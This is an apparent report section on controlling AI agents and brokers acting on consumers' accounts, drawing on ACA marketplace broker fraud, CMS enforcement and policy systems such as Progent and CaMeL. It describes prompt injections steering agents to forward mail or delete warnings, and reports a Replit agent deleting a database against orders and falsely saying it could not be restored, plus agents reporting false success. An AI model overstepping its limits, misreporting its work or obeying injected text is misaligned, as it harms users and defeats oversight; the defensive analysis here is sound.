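Account services that limit AI agents could run into the same problem. For example, a bank that blocks an agent from sending transfers may still let it buy gift cards or add a new payee for the user's next payment. The limit has to cover every action that leads to the same result.

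### Acts that a client's consent does not permit

Federal rules also forbid brokers to do certain things even for a willing client. The current version of 45 CFR 155.220, published in the eCFR as *Ability of States to permit agents and brokers and web-brokers to assist*, prohibits a broker from entering an email address that the broker can open. The phone number and mailing address must belong to the client or her authorized representative, although the mailing address may be a shelter or a P.O. box.

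The client must calculate and attest to her own income projection. The broker may answer questions, such as what counts as income, but may not supply the figure. When a broker requests a special enrollment period, the client must know which event the broker is claiming and authorize the request.

These rules cover the incomes and contact details that dishonest brokers falsified. But the marketplace can't tell from a form who worked out the income, so it has to rely largely on the broker's records. Unless software can check at the time whether a broker is following such limits, they are useful mainly for punishing the broker afterward.

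### The rule on automation

The same regulation prohibits brokers from using "scripting and other automation" to deal with CMS's systems or the direct enrollment websites, unless CMS has given written approval beforehand. CMS amended other broker standards in May 2026 in its *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026). A later copy of the regulation, Lexaris' *45 CFR Part 155*, includes those amendments and has the same wording on automation.

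The regulation doesn't define "scripting" or "automation," but the ordinary meaning covers an AI agent that logs in to an EDE platform, searches for a client and fills in her application. A broker needs written permission from CMS before using such an agent, in addition to the client's consent to everything the agent does.

The rule probably doesn't cover an AI system that summarizes a recorded call or compares plan brochures on the broker's own computer, because the system doesn't interact with CMS's systems or the enrollment websites. Browser extensions that fill in a few fields are harder to classify, and a cautious broker would ask before using one.

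If an AI agent entered a wrong income, the broker might be able to rely on a good-faith defense, which covers failures to provide correct information. That defense does not cover violations of the automation rule, so a broker who had not obtained permission to use automation could lose access to the marketplace or face a civil fine, even if CMS accepted that the wrong income was an honest error.

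The rule applies to brokers and the companies that run broker websites. It does not mention consumers, so a person who asks her own AI agent to renew her plan on HealthCare.gov is not breaking it. A website's terms of use might still restrict her.

CMS also can enforce this rule only if it notices the automation, and an AI agent working in a broker's logged-in browser may look much like the broker. CMS can check for accounts with implausible volumes, such as those that submitted more than 800 enrollments in a day, but a broker whose AI agent files 30 applications a day would not stand out.

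### Caps and delays

An account service can enforce some limits on AI agents automatically. The simplest is an access token's scope, but a scope that permits purchases does not limit how many the agent makes, so the service also needs limits on quantity.

A user who caps each of an AI agent's transactions should also cap the total, because an agent limited to $50 at a time can still spend $1,000 over 20 purchases. The account service is the best place to track the total, because if several sub-agents share a $200 budget and each keeps its own tally, each could spend the full $200.

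Rate caps limit how much can go wrong before someone notices. CMS treated 800 enrollments in a day as a reason to investigate, but by then the enrollments already exist. A hard cap of 100 would have blocked the other 700 until the broker explained them. It would also delay honest brokerages in the busiest week of December, so CMS would need a quick way to grant exceptions. Dishonest brokers could also get around the cap by spreading their work over several accounts.

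Delays help with actions that are hard to undo. A bank can hold the first transfer to a new payee for a day, and an email service can keep deleted messages for a month. If Summer Yue's AI agent had been limited to moving her messages to a trash folder, she would not have had to run to her computer.

A delay protects the account holder only if she learns about the pending action in time. The marketplace already had a delay in effect, since a plan change submitted in March might not start until April. This did not help many victims because nobody told them about the change. Delays can also do harm near a deadline. An AI agent that submits a plan change on December 15 and then waits 24 hours would miss the cutoff for January coverage.

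### Policy systems outside the model

Developers can write more detailed limits into software that checks each action before the AI agent carries it out. Like AP2's checks, this software is ordinary code, so a persuasive web page can't influence it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses rules to limit an AI agent's use of tools. Each rule names a tool, such as one for sending money, and sets conditions on the details of each request. A rule might allow payments of up to $200 to the user's landlord and refuse all others. When a request breaks a rule, the system can stop the agent, send it an explanation or ask the user.

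The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, with 629 prompt injection tests. The first version of the paper reported that the attack success rate fell from 41.2 percent to 2.2 percent. A revised version reported 0 percent, with little effect on the agents' ability to complete tasks.

Those results depend on good rules. Progent can use a model to write them from the user's request, which saves work. But if the model misunderstands the request, it may write a rule that permits the resulting mistake.

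CaMeL, from Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), controls the AI agent's plan as well as its individual actions. Suppose Elena, the marketplace customer from the earlier examples, asks an AI agent to email her insurance summary to the accountant named in her notes:

1. A planning model sees only Elena's request. It writes a short program that finds the accountant's address, fetches the summary and sends it.
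2. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address. It has no access to any tools.
3. Separate software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before the email goes out, the software checks a policy, for example that this recipient is allowed to see the summary.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward all of Elena's mail, that instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the notes. It might still cause the second model to return the wrong address, so the check in step 4 is also necessary.

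CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. It also processed nearly three times as much text. Some failures come from the design. A request such as "do what my landlord's email asks" is difficult because the AI agent has to read the email before it can plan. CaMeL also can't stop an attacker from distorting a summary that the user then relies on.

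Later systems have extended the approach. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and use the labels to decide which actions to permit. Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, apply the separation to AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner must write out the whole task, including possible branches, before it sees the screen. Their AI agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models on a computer-use benchmark. An attacker could also alter what appears on the screen to steer the AI agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

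That is a much larger loss than with CaMeL on AgentDojo, where each tool has a defined function. Many consumer AI agents work in a browser, so the computer-use result may be the better guide to how much they would lose with such protection.

The benchmark attacks and most of the models in these tests are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models resist more injections without help. But outside limits are useful even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that everyday pressures led AI agents to exceed their authority more often than malicious instructions did. A rule like Progent's would block a forbidden payment in either case, because it checks the payment and not the reason for it. CaMeL's separation of models is more specific to injection. If the planning model misreads Elena's own request, only the policy can block the resulting action.

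### A policy for renewing a health plan

Suppose Elena asks her AI agent to renew her $20-a-month plan for 2027. The signed mandate in the earlier example covered one submission, but a policy for the agent covers everything it might try during the renewal. This policy assumes that the software can recognize each action and that the limits expire when open enrollment ends.

| Decision | Action | Conditions |
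|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Read her current plan, her application and marketplace notices | Her own records only |
| Allowed | Compare 2027 plans | Up to 100 page requests an hour |
| Allowed | Fill in a draft application | Income must be the figure Elena gave |
| Allowed | Submit a renewal of the same plan | Premium under $40, deductible no higher than $1,500, one submission, after a 24-hour hold with a message to Elena |
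| Needs approval | Renew the same plan outside those limits | Elena sees the old and new costs together |
| Needs approval | Choose a different plan or insurer | Elena sees what would change |
| Needs approval | Change the income or the people covered | Elena supplies the new facts |
| Needs approval | Authorize a broker | Elena sees the broker's name and how long the access lasts |
| Forbidden | Change her phone number, email or mailing address | None |
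| Forbidden | Open messages that contain passcodes | None |
| Forbidden | Start a second application or cancel her coverage | None |
| Forbidden | Anything not listed | Elena can add it to the policy herself |

If the new premium is $31 and nothing else has changed, the AI agent can schedule the renewal, and Elena has a day to stop it. If the premium is $46, the agent asks her first. It also asks her first when the insurer has replaced her plan with a similar one, because the plan number no longer matches.

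If the AI agent gets an error when it tries to renew, it might start a new application to finish the task. Brokers could try to get around the July 2024 block the same way. The policy forbids the agent from starting a new application, so it has to report the error to Elena. It also can't change her email address, whether by following an injected instruction or by mistake.

Elena may legitimately need to take some of the forbidden actions, such as updating her phone number, but she can do that herself in a minute or two. An AI agent that could change the number for her could also redirect every later warning about her account.

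Like the open mandate, the policy doesn't check whether the plan still covers Elena's cardiologist, and it would allow the renewal even if a better, cheaper plan had become available. The income rule checks only that the figure matches what Elena said, not whether it is correct. If her hours have increased since she gave it, she may owe money at tax time.

Enforcement would also be difficult in a browser. A tool called "submit renewal" is easy to match to a rule, but an AI agent working on a website sends clicks and keystrokes. The policy software would have to work out which click submits an enrollment, and it could get this wrong after the website is redesigned. The marketplace knows what each request does, so it could enforce the same policy much more reliably if it could tell the agent's requests from Elena's.

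## Notices to the account holder and logs of what was done

A 24-hour hold on Elena's renewal protects her only if she sees the message about it. The federal marketplace sent consumers few messages about what brokers did, and some went to contact details a broker had entered.

### What CMS did not tell consumers

CMS officials told GAO that the agency did not notify consumers when a broker searched for their record, enrolled them or changed their enrollment, except through a letter about eligibility. CMS generates that letter whenever someone changes the eligibility application, for example by updating an address or income. The letter lists the coverage and financial help the household qualifies for and any steps it still has to take. A broker who switched a consumer's plan or took over a commission without changing the application might therefore not trigger a letter.

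The officials said insurers were responsible for telling consumers about new or terminated coverage. When CMS canceled duplicate enrollments in 2024, it warned brokers that neither they nor their clients would hear about the cancellations immediately, but said insurers had to notify the clients. Insurers generally write to the address on the enrollment, so a false address can keep their letters, too, from reaching the consumer.

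Most consumers choose to get CMS notices by mail. Those who choose email or text get only an alert, and have to log in to HealthCare.gov or an EDE platform to read the notice. Someone whose broker handled the whole application may never have set up an account.

The authorization requests that began in October 2026 partly fill this gap by notifying consumers that a broker wants access. The requests don't cover what the broker does afterward. GAO recommended that CMS notify consumers of brokers' activity, as some state marketplaces do, but still listed the recommendation as open in August 2026.

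### Notices that go to the wrong person

When someone changes the contact details on an application, CMS sends the new eligibility letter only to the updated details. A dishonest broker who replaces a client's email address with his own therefore receives the letter that might have warned her. A made-up address works almost as well for him because nobody reads the letter.

GAO found both kinds of address in the 2024 enrollment data. Two organizations representing brokers also told GAO that dishonest brokers had changed clients' details. GAO has not published a count and is still investigating.

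Credit card companies face a similar trick, in which a thief changes a customer's address and then orders a new card. Under federal identity theft rules, a company that receives such an order within 30 days of an address change must, before sending the card, notify the customer at the old address or by another agreed method, or otherwise verify the change. CMS could likewise write to both the old and new contacts. The message to the old contact should include few details, because a former partner may be the one reading it.

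An AI agent can intercept a notice without changing any contact details. If it manages the user's email, it might archive a bank's warning as clutter, or a prompt injection might make it delete the warning. A bank can reduce this risk by also sending important alerts through its own phone app, provided the AI agent does not control the phone.

Users would probably stop reading alerts if they got one for every click, as they stop reading approval prompts. An account service could send immediate alerts about new delegates, changed contact details and anything that costs money or affects coverage, and leave the rest in a log the user can check.

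### Who found out first

Tiesha Foreman, the Georgia plaintiff in the TrueCoverage lawsuit, got no timely warning of changes to her insurance. She told WFTV, a Florida television station, that an insurance card she had presented turned out to be invalid. She then received a tax form that amounted to a $1,700 bill for insurance she had never signed up for. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that she learned of another switch from a refund notice for a plan she had not canceled.

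Tax filing is an unreliable way to discover an unauthorized policy, because a household that never files a return may not learn of it. In preliminary results from December 2025, GAO could find no evidence of tax-return reconciliation for more than $21 billion in advance tax credits for 2023, about 32 percent of the credits paid for enrollees who had provided a Social Security number. Many of those enrollees may have been entitled to the money.

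Brokers often noticed changes sooner because their software checked for them. According to HealthSherpa's *Monitoring agent of record (AOR)*, the platform receives the name of each client's broker of record from CMS and flags policies where that name doesn't match the broker's account. Brokers can also see a list of clients they may be losing and a history of each client's plans.

*On broker fraud in the ACA marketplace*, an April 2024 post on the health policy blog xpostfactoid, reported that Shelli Quenga's nonprofit brokerage in South Carolina had flagged 34 permission or broker-of-record problems among about 3,500 enrollments, roughly 1 percent. Quenga said a broker who spotted a switch could not file a consumer complaint about it. The client had to file it, and many clients had low incomes, several jobs and little time for paperwork.

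These alerts protect commissions, so they work best for people who already have a broker. When a stranger enrolls an uninsured person, there is no previous broker to notice. Such unauthorized enrollments made up most of the confirmed complaints in every year GAO counted.

An alert also doesn't prove misconduct. HealthSherpa gives innocent explanations, such as a client moving to another state or a child growing too old for a parent's plan, and advises brokers to ask the client.

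The TrueCoverage lawsuit alleged that the defendants used their own platforms partly to make the switches harder for other platforms to detect. According to its current guide, HealthSherpa gets its data from CMS, so it should show changes made elsewhere once the systems synchronize. The allegation may reflect delays or an earlier arrangement.

### Three records of one enrollment

A disputed enrollment can leave evidence with the broker, the platform and the marketplace.

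| | Proof of consent | Platform activity log | Marketplace transaction history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps it | The broker | The company running the EDE platform | CMS |
| How long | At least ten years | At least ten years for web-brokers' audit trails | Long enough for GAO to get 2023 data in October 2024 |
| Who reads it | CMS, if it asks | The company, and CMS during an audit | CMS, its contractor and GAO |
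| What it can answer | What did the consumer agree to? | Which login did what, and when? | What changed, and which producer number was on the change? |
| What it can't answer | Did the broker keep to the agreement? | Did the consumer want the change? | Why did the broker make the change? |

In the earlier example, where Mark switched Elena's plan without her agreement, the transaction history would show a new insurer on December 10. The platform's log would show that someone used Mark's login. Only his recording of their November call would show that Elena had asked to keep her old plan, so an investigator would need all three records.

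Proof of consent can be minimal. Brokers must explain the legal statements at the end of an application, but CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) allows them to document this with one sentence in which the client confirms the explanation. CMS also accepts a written transcript of an unrecorded conversation if it contains the required information. Neither record would let an investigator hear what the broker said.

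Marketplace call center workers can't see these records, according to CMS's *Tips for Agents & Brokers When Using the Marketplace Call Center* (2025). If a consumer phones to say she never agreed to a plan, the worker can't look up the broker's evidence. The call center keeps a separate record of which brokers a consumer has authorized to speak for her.

According to KFF Health News' *HealthSherpa and Insurers Team Up To Curb Unauthorized ACA Enrollment Schemes*, HealthSherpa and several insurers planned in 2024 to use software to check whether brokers had filed proof of consent. The companies also planned to report fake consent to regulators.

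The platform's log is better evidence of who acted than the transaction history, because each request in it carries the broker's login. The history shows a producer number, which may belong to someone else, so GAO could not be sure who had submitted the suspicious changes it found. CMS's *Immediate Changes to Reduce Unauthorized Marketplace Activities* later stopped people from adding or changing producer numbers through HealthCare.gov. Brokers now have to change them through an EDE platform, within the platform's limits, where each change is tied to a login.

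HealthSherpa's *What should I do if I suspect another agent has claimed my client?* warns that an insurer may list a different broker of record from the one on the platform, because insurers apply their own rules.

Technical logs, which can contain details such as internet addresses, may not be kept as long as business records. CMS's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* says the agency keeps its own security logs in active storage for 12 months and archives them for 18 months. According to the audit firm Coalfire, CMS requires state marketplaces and similar organizations to keep technical logs for at least 90 days online and one year offline, but business records for ten years offline.

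If those two periods run one after the other, a marketplace could delete the technical log of a January 10, 2026 enrollment around April 10, 2027. Someone who discovered the policy a few days later, while finishing her taxes, would be too late to use the log. Logs should last longer than people usually take to notice a problem.

### AI agents that misreport what they did

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He told the agent to stop making changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had trusted the agent's report, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

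Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) documented similar errors in *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which 20 researchers interacted with AI agents that had email accounts and other tools. One agent was supposed to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool to do so. It reset its own email setup and reported success, but the message remained on the provider's server. The researchers chose striking cases, so the study is evidence that such false reports happen, but it doesn't measure how often.

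An AI agent may also give a wrong explanation for something it actually did, as Matt Smith's agent did when he asked about the 72 eggs.

The account service should keep its own log of the requests it receives and the changes it makes. A shop can confirm that it sold 72 eggs, and an email provider can check whether a message is still on its server, whatever the AI agent reports. The agent's vendor should also keep a log, because the account service usually has no record of what the user asked for. If the two logs disagree, an investigator can start with the discrepancy.

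The account service also has a stake in what its log shows. For example, a shop that wants to avoid a refund benefits if its log shows that the customer approved the purchase. Giving the user a copy of each entry when it is made makes it harder for either company to change its version of events later.

### One log entry

Suppose Elena's AI agent renews her plan under the policy described earlier. The marketplace enforces the policy, messages Elena about the 24-hour hold and writes this log entry. The details are invented.

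| Field | Entry | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Elena, 2027 application | Marketplace |
| AI agent and version | Agent 4471, software version 4.2, model version 7.1 | Marketplace for the agent's identifier, vendor for the versions |
| Authorized by | Elena, who signed the policy on November 10, 2026 | Marketplace |
| Scope | One renewal of the same plan, premium under $40, deductible up to $1,500 | Marketplace |
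| Request received | November 12, 2:03 p.m. | Marketplace |
| Shown to Elena | "Your plan will renew at $31 a month. Reply STOP by 2:03 p.m. tomorrow." | Marketplace |
| Her response | None | Marketplace |
| What changed | Coverage extended through 2027, premium from $20 to $31 | Marketplace |
| What stayed the same | Insurer, deductible, income, contact details, no broker of record | Marketplace |
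| Completed | November 13, 2:03 p.m. | Marketplace |
| How to reverse it | Choose another plan by December 15 for coverage from January 1 | Marketplace |

The entry lists Elena's response as "none" rather than "approved." Her permission came from the policy she signed on November 10, and the message only gave her a chance to object. If the marketplace recorded her silence as approval, it would overstate the evidence that she consented.

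If the same mistake appeared in many accounts, the vendor could use the version numbers to check whether the renewals all came from one faulty update, and the marketplace could use them to find the other people affected. The marketplace can't see which model is running on the vendor's servers, so it has to rely on the version numbers the vendor reports unless someone audits the vendor.

If a sub-agent had submitted the renewal, the entry should also identify that sub-agent and the AI agent that gave it the job. Otherwise Elena might cancel the main AI agent's access while the sub-agent kept its own token.

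The entry doesn't record why the AI agent renewed the plan. If the agent had assured Elena that the plan still covered her cardiologist, the evidence would be in their conversation, which the vendor keeps. The marketplace's log could show only whether the agent had looked up the plan's doctors on the marketplace's site.

### Making later changes visible

Anyone with enough access to a log can edit it. In the Benefitalign investigation, CMS suspected tampering with one file but could not tell whether anyone had altered the other 33,000.

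A hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. The marketplace could protect Elena's log as follows:

1. It calculates a fingerprint of the first entry.
2. It adds that fingerprint to the second entry and calculates a fingerprint of the two together.
3. It continues in the same way, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.
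4. At the end of each day, it sends the latest fingerprint to an independent organization.

If someone later changed the premium in Elena's entry from $31 to $39, the entry's fingerprint would no longer match, nor would any later ones. The person could recalculate the whole chain, but the result would differ from the fingerprint the other organization held. Without step 4, whoever controlled the log could rewrite it unnoticed.

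Certificate Transparency, which the Internet Engineering Task Force described in RFC 6962 in 2013, already protects the web's security certificates in a similar way. It uses public logs that outsiders can check for deleted or altered entries.

A hash chain doesn't check whether log entries are true. If an AI agent reports an approval that never happened and the marketplace records it as fact, the chain will preserve the error. It also can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

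### Laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and the organizations using the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027.

The high-risk category includes some AI systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and some that insurers use to price health coverage. An AI agent that shops for a consumer would probably fall outside it. Keeping logs for six months would also be too short for problems like those in the marketplace, where a victim might not learn of a policy until the next tax season.

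In the United States, Regulation E already requires bank statements to list the amount and date of each electronic transfer from a consumer's account, and any third party who received the money, regardless of who started the payment. But the statement doesn't have to show whether the customer or her AI agent made the transfer.

Technical standards are starting to cover AI agents more directly. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names for log fields such as the AI agent's identifier, the model and the tools it used. Common names would make logs from different companies easier to compare. The project is mainly meant to help developers find faults and measure performance, so a log that follows it might not contain proof of the user's consent.

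### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A log complete enough to settle any dispute would also be a detailed record of someone's private life. An AI agent that works by looking at the screen may send its vendor an image of every page it visits. A year of these images could include bank balances, medical results and messages from people who never agreed to use the AI agent.

Companies may also have to keep logs that users want deleted. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, including conversations deleted by users who had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended that September.

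One way to reduce the risk is to record less. CMS's policy is to include personal information in its own security logs only when necessary. OpenTelemetry similarly recommends that software not record the text of prompts and replies by default. Elena's entry should include the change in her premium, but not an image of her whole application.

The marketplace could also store sensitive details separately and put only their fingerprint in the hash chain, so that it could later delete the details without breaking the chain. But a fingerprint of a predictable value is easy to reverse. Someone who wanted to know Elena's income could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible figure until one matched. The marketplace can prevent this by combining the income with a long, secret random number before calculating the fingerprint, as long as it deletes that number along with the income.

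Different parts of a log can also be kept for different lengths of time. An AI company might delete screen images after 30 days, while the account service keeps a short record of each change for several years. A user who found a problem in the second month could then prove what changed, but perhaps not what the AI agent had seen when it acted.

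## Detecting misuse, withdrawing access and repairing the damage

Logs can show that a delegate has probably misused an account, but someone has to decide whether to cut off access. In 2024, CMS suspended about 850 brokers on suspicion and later let all of them back.

### The 850 suspensions

CMS suspended 200 brokers between June 21 and July 10, 2024, and the total reached 850 by October. It acted on "reasonable suspicion" that they had been involved in unauthorized enrollments or plan switches. Suspended brokers could not handle marketplace enrollments or earn commissions on them.

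Many of the removed brokers were soon working again. The brokers' association NABIP counted 491 reinstated of the 678 removed from June through September 2024, or 72 percent. By May 2025, CMS had reinstated all 850 removed brokers. According to Bagdoyan, officials told GAO that the agency did this to better follow its own legal procedures. Peter Nelson, who heads CMS's marketplace office, said brokers' due process rights required it, but at least one state regulator thought the decision undercut consumer protection (Lotven, 2025, *Regulator Presses CCIIO On Broker Reinstatements*).

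Some brokers say CMS's algorithms flagged them by mistake and that they lost clients and income before they regained access. Rupe reported in *Health agents prepare for potential class action suit against CMS* that a law firm was collecting such stories for a possible lawsuit, so the brokers who provided them may hope for compensation.

CMS reinstated the brokers because it had not followed a process that would let it keep them out, so the reinstatements don't show that they were innocent. Honest brokers lost months of income, and any dishonest ones regained access to the marketplace.

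A January 2025 rule now lets CMS suspend a broker immediately over an "unacceptable risk" to the marketplace or its customers, according to RISE. A June 2025 rule set "preponderance of the evidence" as the standard for permanently terminating a broker, meaning that a violation must be more likely than not. A federal judge vacated most of the June rule a year later, so that standard may no longer apply (Parduhn, 2026, *Judge vacates most of controversial 2025 ACA enrollment, eligibility rule*).

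It makes sense to require less evidence for a temporary suspension than for a permanent ban, because waiting for proof gives a dishonest broker time to enroll more people. But a broker suspended through open enrollment can lose most of a year's new business, so suspensions need a quick review.

### Brokers with many applications lacking Social Security numbers

In late July 2026, CMS announced that it would notify 100 brokers that it intended to terminate their marketplace agreements, alleging that they had submitted applications without Social Security numbers (Cirrone and Mizell, 2026, *Trump admin puts Obamacare Marketplace agents on notice for possible violations*). Brokers' groups praised the effort to remove fraud but said enforcement had to be based on evidence (Rupe, 2026, *Industry groups urge caution in the wake of CMS action against ACA*).

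A notice at least gives the broker a chance to respond before losing access. The actuarial firm Wakely points out in *Potential CMS ACA Marketplace Disenrollments* that a missing Social Security number does not by itself make an enrollment improper. Some immigrants can legally buy marketplace coverage without one, so a broker who mainly serves immigrants will submit more such applications. An unusually high rate of missing numbers is therefore a good reason to examine a broker's consent records, but it is weaker grounds for termination unless CMS compares the broker with others who have similar clients.

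### The freeze on new brokers

On September 22, 2026, CMS stopped registering new brokers. CMS Administrator Mehmet Oz said the freeze would last six months, covering all of open enrollment. The agency said the freeze would help prevent fraud among new brokers, and Oz pointed to brokers who had gone to prison for making millions from improper enrollments.

CMS imposed the freeze through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Two broker associations sued, arguing that CMS had misused an emergency power to skip the usual comment period, according to Marketplace's *Ahead of ACA open enrollment, Trump fraud concerns hamper insurance brokers* (2026). Johnny Wallin's agency in Texas had hired seven people for the season and had to let the new brokers go.

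In early November, after open enrollment had started, a federal court in Maryland struck down the freeze. The judge agreed that it would cause brokers irreparable harm, and new brokers could begin training immediately (Hughes (2026), in *Judge sides with ACA brokers, lifts moratorium on new registrations*).

The freeze did not match the known abuse very well. It let about 96,000 registered brokers keep working, including any dishonest ones. It might have stopped people like the Missouri defendants, who allegedly used stolen identities to get new licenses, but it also kept out every honest newcomer. Starting October 12, CMS was going to require consumers to authorize their brokers, whether new or existing.

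### The cancellation of 315,000 enrollments

On the day it announced the freeze, the government also said it was canceling 315,000 "unauthorized enrollments" that covered more than 760,000 people (Scripps News' *Trump admin cancels Obamacare coverage for 760,000, citing improper signups* (2026)). It planned to recover $2.2 billion in tax credits, or about $7,000 per enrollment.

CMS had canceled unauthorized coverage before, but mostly in response to complaints. This time it decided for itself which enrollments to cancel and gave few details about how it chose them. Appleby (2026) reported in *After booting 760K off ACA health plans, the Trump administration adds some* that some people who lost coverage were not "phantoms," contrary to the government's claim.

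CMS said it was confident that the enrollees were fake partly because they had filed no medical claims. But surveys show that about a quarter of people with coverage don't see a doctor or get medicine in a given year. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 enrollees are phantoms who never file a claim:

- Phantoms with no claims: 100
- Real enrollees with no claims: 900 × 25% = 225
- Share of enrollees with no claims who are phantoms: 100 ÷ 325 = 31%

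In this example, canceling everyone without a claim would remove more than two real people for every phantom enrollee. The error could be larger if CMS looked only at 2026 coverage, because enrollees had less than nine months to see a doctor.

The absence of claims is stronger evidence of misuse for a family than for one person. The canceled enrollments covered an average of 2.4 people each. If each person independently had a one-in-four chance of filing no claims, two people would both file none about 6 percent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since healthy people often live with other healthy people, but it would still be lower than the figure for one person.

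According to Wakely, HHS had earlier identified about 1 million highly suspicious enrollments that involved a broker, had no Social Security number on the application and had members who paid no premium. CMS could remove many false alarms by combining these signs with an absence of claims. But the signs are not independent, because healthy, low-income immigrants who used a broker could meet all of these criteria.

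The Missouri case involves more than half a million supposed customers, most of them allegedly invented. The case makes fake enrollment on this scale more plausible, and the policies CMS canceled may include some from this case.

By late October, CMS had reinstated 51 people. The number could be so low because nearly all the enrollees were fake or had never wanted coverage, or because many real people had not yet noticed that their coverage had ended. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may not learn that their plan is gone until they need it, just as an unauthorized policy can go unnoticed for months. Five weeks was too short to distinguish between these explanations, and CMS was already investigating another 400,000 enrollees.

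CMS could have tested its criteria directly by contacting a random sample of the enrollees before canceling anyone, using addresses from an independent source such as tax records, to estimate how many were real, willing customers. It could also have suspended the monthly tax credits first and canceled later, though a real enrollee would then have faced the full premium.

The cancellations also affect other customers, because the average cost of the remaining members rises if healthy people and phantom enrollees leave. Wakely calculates that removing 10 percent of members would raise average claims per member by about 10 percent if none of those removed had used any care. Insurers had nearly finished setting prices for 2027, so the effect may appear mainly in 2028 premiums.

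### Why the estimates differ so widely

Estimates of the problem range from 160,000 applications to more than 6 million people. The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank, produced the highest estimate by comparing the number of enrollees who reported incomes just above the poverty line with the number of people at that income level in census surveys. For 2025, it found about 6.4 million more enrollees in that group than it thought could be eligible.

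| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | At least 160,000 applications for 2024 | Applications changed by three or more brokers for the same start date |
| CMS | 250,000 people in 2025 | Enrollees whose coverage CMS canceled as unauthorized |
| CMS, reported by GAO | 299,604 complaints in 2025 | Confirmed complaints about unauthorized enrollments and switches |
| CMS | More than 760,000 people in 2026 | Enrollees on policies CMS canceled that September |
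| HHS | 5.6 million people in 2025 | Enrollment growth that HHS could not otherwise explain |
| Paragon | 6.4 million people in 2025 | Low-income sign-ups beyond the number in census surveys |

The millions in the last two rows include people who knew they were enrolling but misstated their incomes. If a waitress overestimates her income to qualify for a free plan, her enrollment counts as improper, although she chose the plan and may use it every month. GAO's count would leave her out unless several brokers had competed for her application, and it would also leave out a phantom enrollee signed up by a single broker.

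Nelson and colleagues reached the HHS estimate by subtraction. Their figures imply the following calculation for 2025:

- Enrollment in February 2025: about 22.1 million
- Normal enrollment, based on 2019: about 10.5 million
- People who came from Medicaid, other insurance or no insurance: 6.1 million
- Remainder: 22.1 − 10.5 − 6.1 = 5.5 million (elsewhere the brief gives 5.6 million)

The estimate therefore counts everything the team failed to explain as improper. For example, 4.8 million people signed up through a special enrollment period for those losing Medicaid, and the brief assumes that only about 2 million of them account for lasting growth. If another million stayed, the estimate would fall by a million. Paragon's method similarly depends on surveys that measure income differently from the marketplace, which asks people to predict their income.

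The HHS team also attributes the whole 2.9 million drop in enrollment between 2025 and 2026 to its efforts against improper enrollment. Policy experts dispute this, and Appleby (2026) notes in *Kennedy, Oz Contend Fraud Crackdown, Not Skyrocketing Prices, Led Millions To Leave* that political appointees and allies of the president wrote most of the report. Many people probably left because of the price. The larger tax credits had just expired, and keeping the same plan would have cost the average subsidized enrollee 114 percent more, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million After Big Jump*.

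Only a minority of the people CMS removed were victims of brokers. A CMS fact sheet reports that the agency ended subsidies for nearly 1.5 million people in about a year. Of these, 250,000, or about one in six, had coverage they never authorized. Most of the 1.5 million also had Medicaid or had failed to file the required tax forms.

CMS's complaint figures also conflict. In the fact sheet, CMS reports that complaints fell 31 percent, from 180,750 in January to October 2024 to 124,533 in the same months of 2025. GAO, also using CMS figures, reports that confirmed complaints rose 16 percent over the full year. If both counts used the same definition, more than half of the 2025 complaints would have arrived in November and December, so the definitions probably differed.

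Complaints also miss many plan switches. CMS estimated that about 200,000 consumers had their plans switched without consent in 2025, almost seven times the number of confirmed complaints about switches. The fall in those complaints after the July 2024 block is good evidence that unauthorized switching declined, but the complaints understate how much remained.

These figures support only a range of estimates. Unauthorized enrollments and switches affected at least hundreds of thousands of people a year. The estimates in the millions mostly concern whether people were eligible for their subsidies, a different problem that requires different controls.

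### How long repairs took

People who complained in the first half of 2024 waited an average of 53 days for CMS to resolve an unauthorized enrollment and about 18 days for an unauthorized plan switch. By October 2024, the averages were 52 and 16 days. In 2025, CMS cut them to about 5 days for enrollments and 7 for switches.

When the marketplace confirms a complaint, it promises to work with the insurer and the IRS to cancel the unauthorized plan, repay incorrect charges, correct the tax forms and put the person back in the plan she chose. CMS can backdate many of these corrections. For example, if an insurer restores her plan from March 1, it can pay for an April doctor's visit that the unauthorized plan didn't cover.

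Correcting the enrollment can't undo a missed surgery date or weeks without medication. During a 53-day wait, a patient who refills a prescription monthly would miss at least one refill unless she paid for it herself. Someone who canceled a specialist's appointment may have to rejoin the waiting list at the end.

Repairs also fail if the delegate still has access to the account. The plan of Keith Jones, who lives in Bradenton, Florida, was changed several times in 2025 without his permission. He told KFF Health News, in a story that InsuranceNewsNet republished, that while he was on the phone with the marketplace fixing the third change, "there was someone opening a new policy without my consent." He was left with health problems and large premium bills that he said he did not owe.

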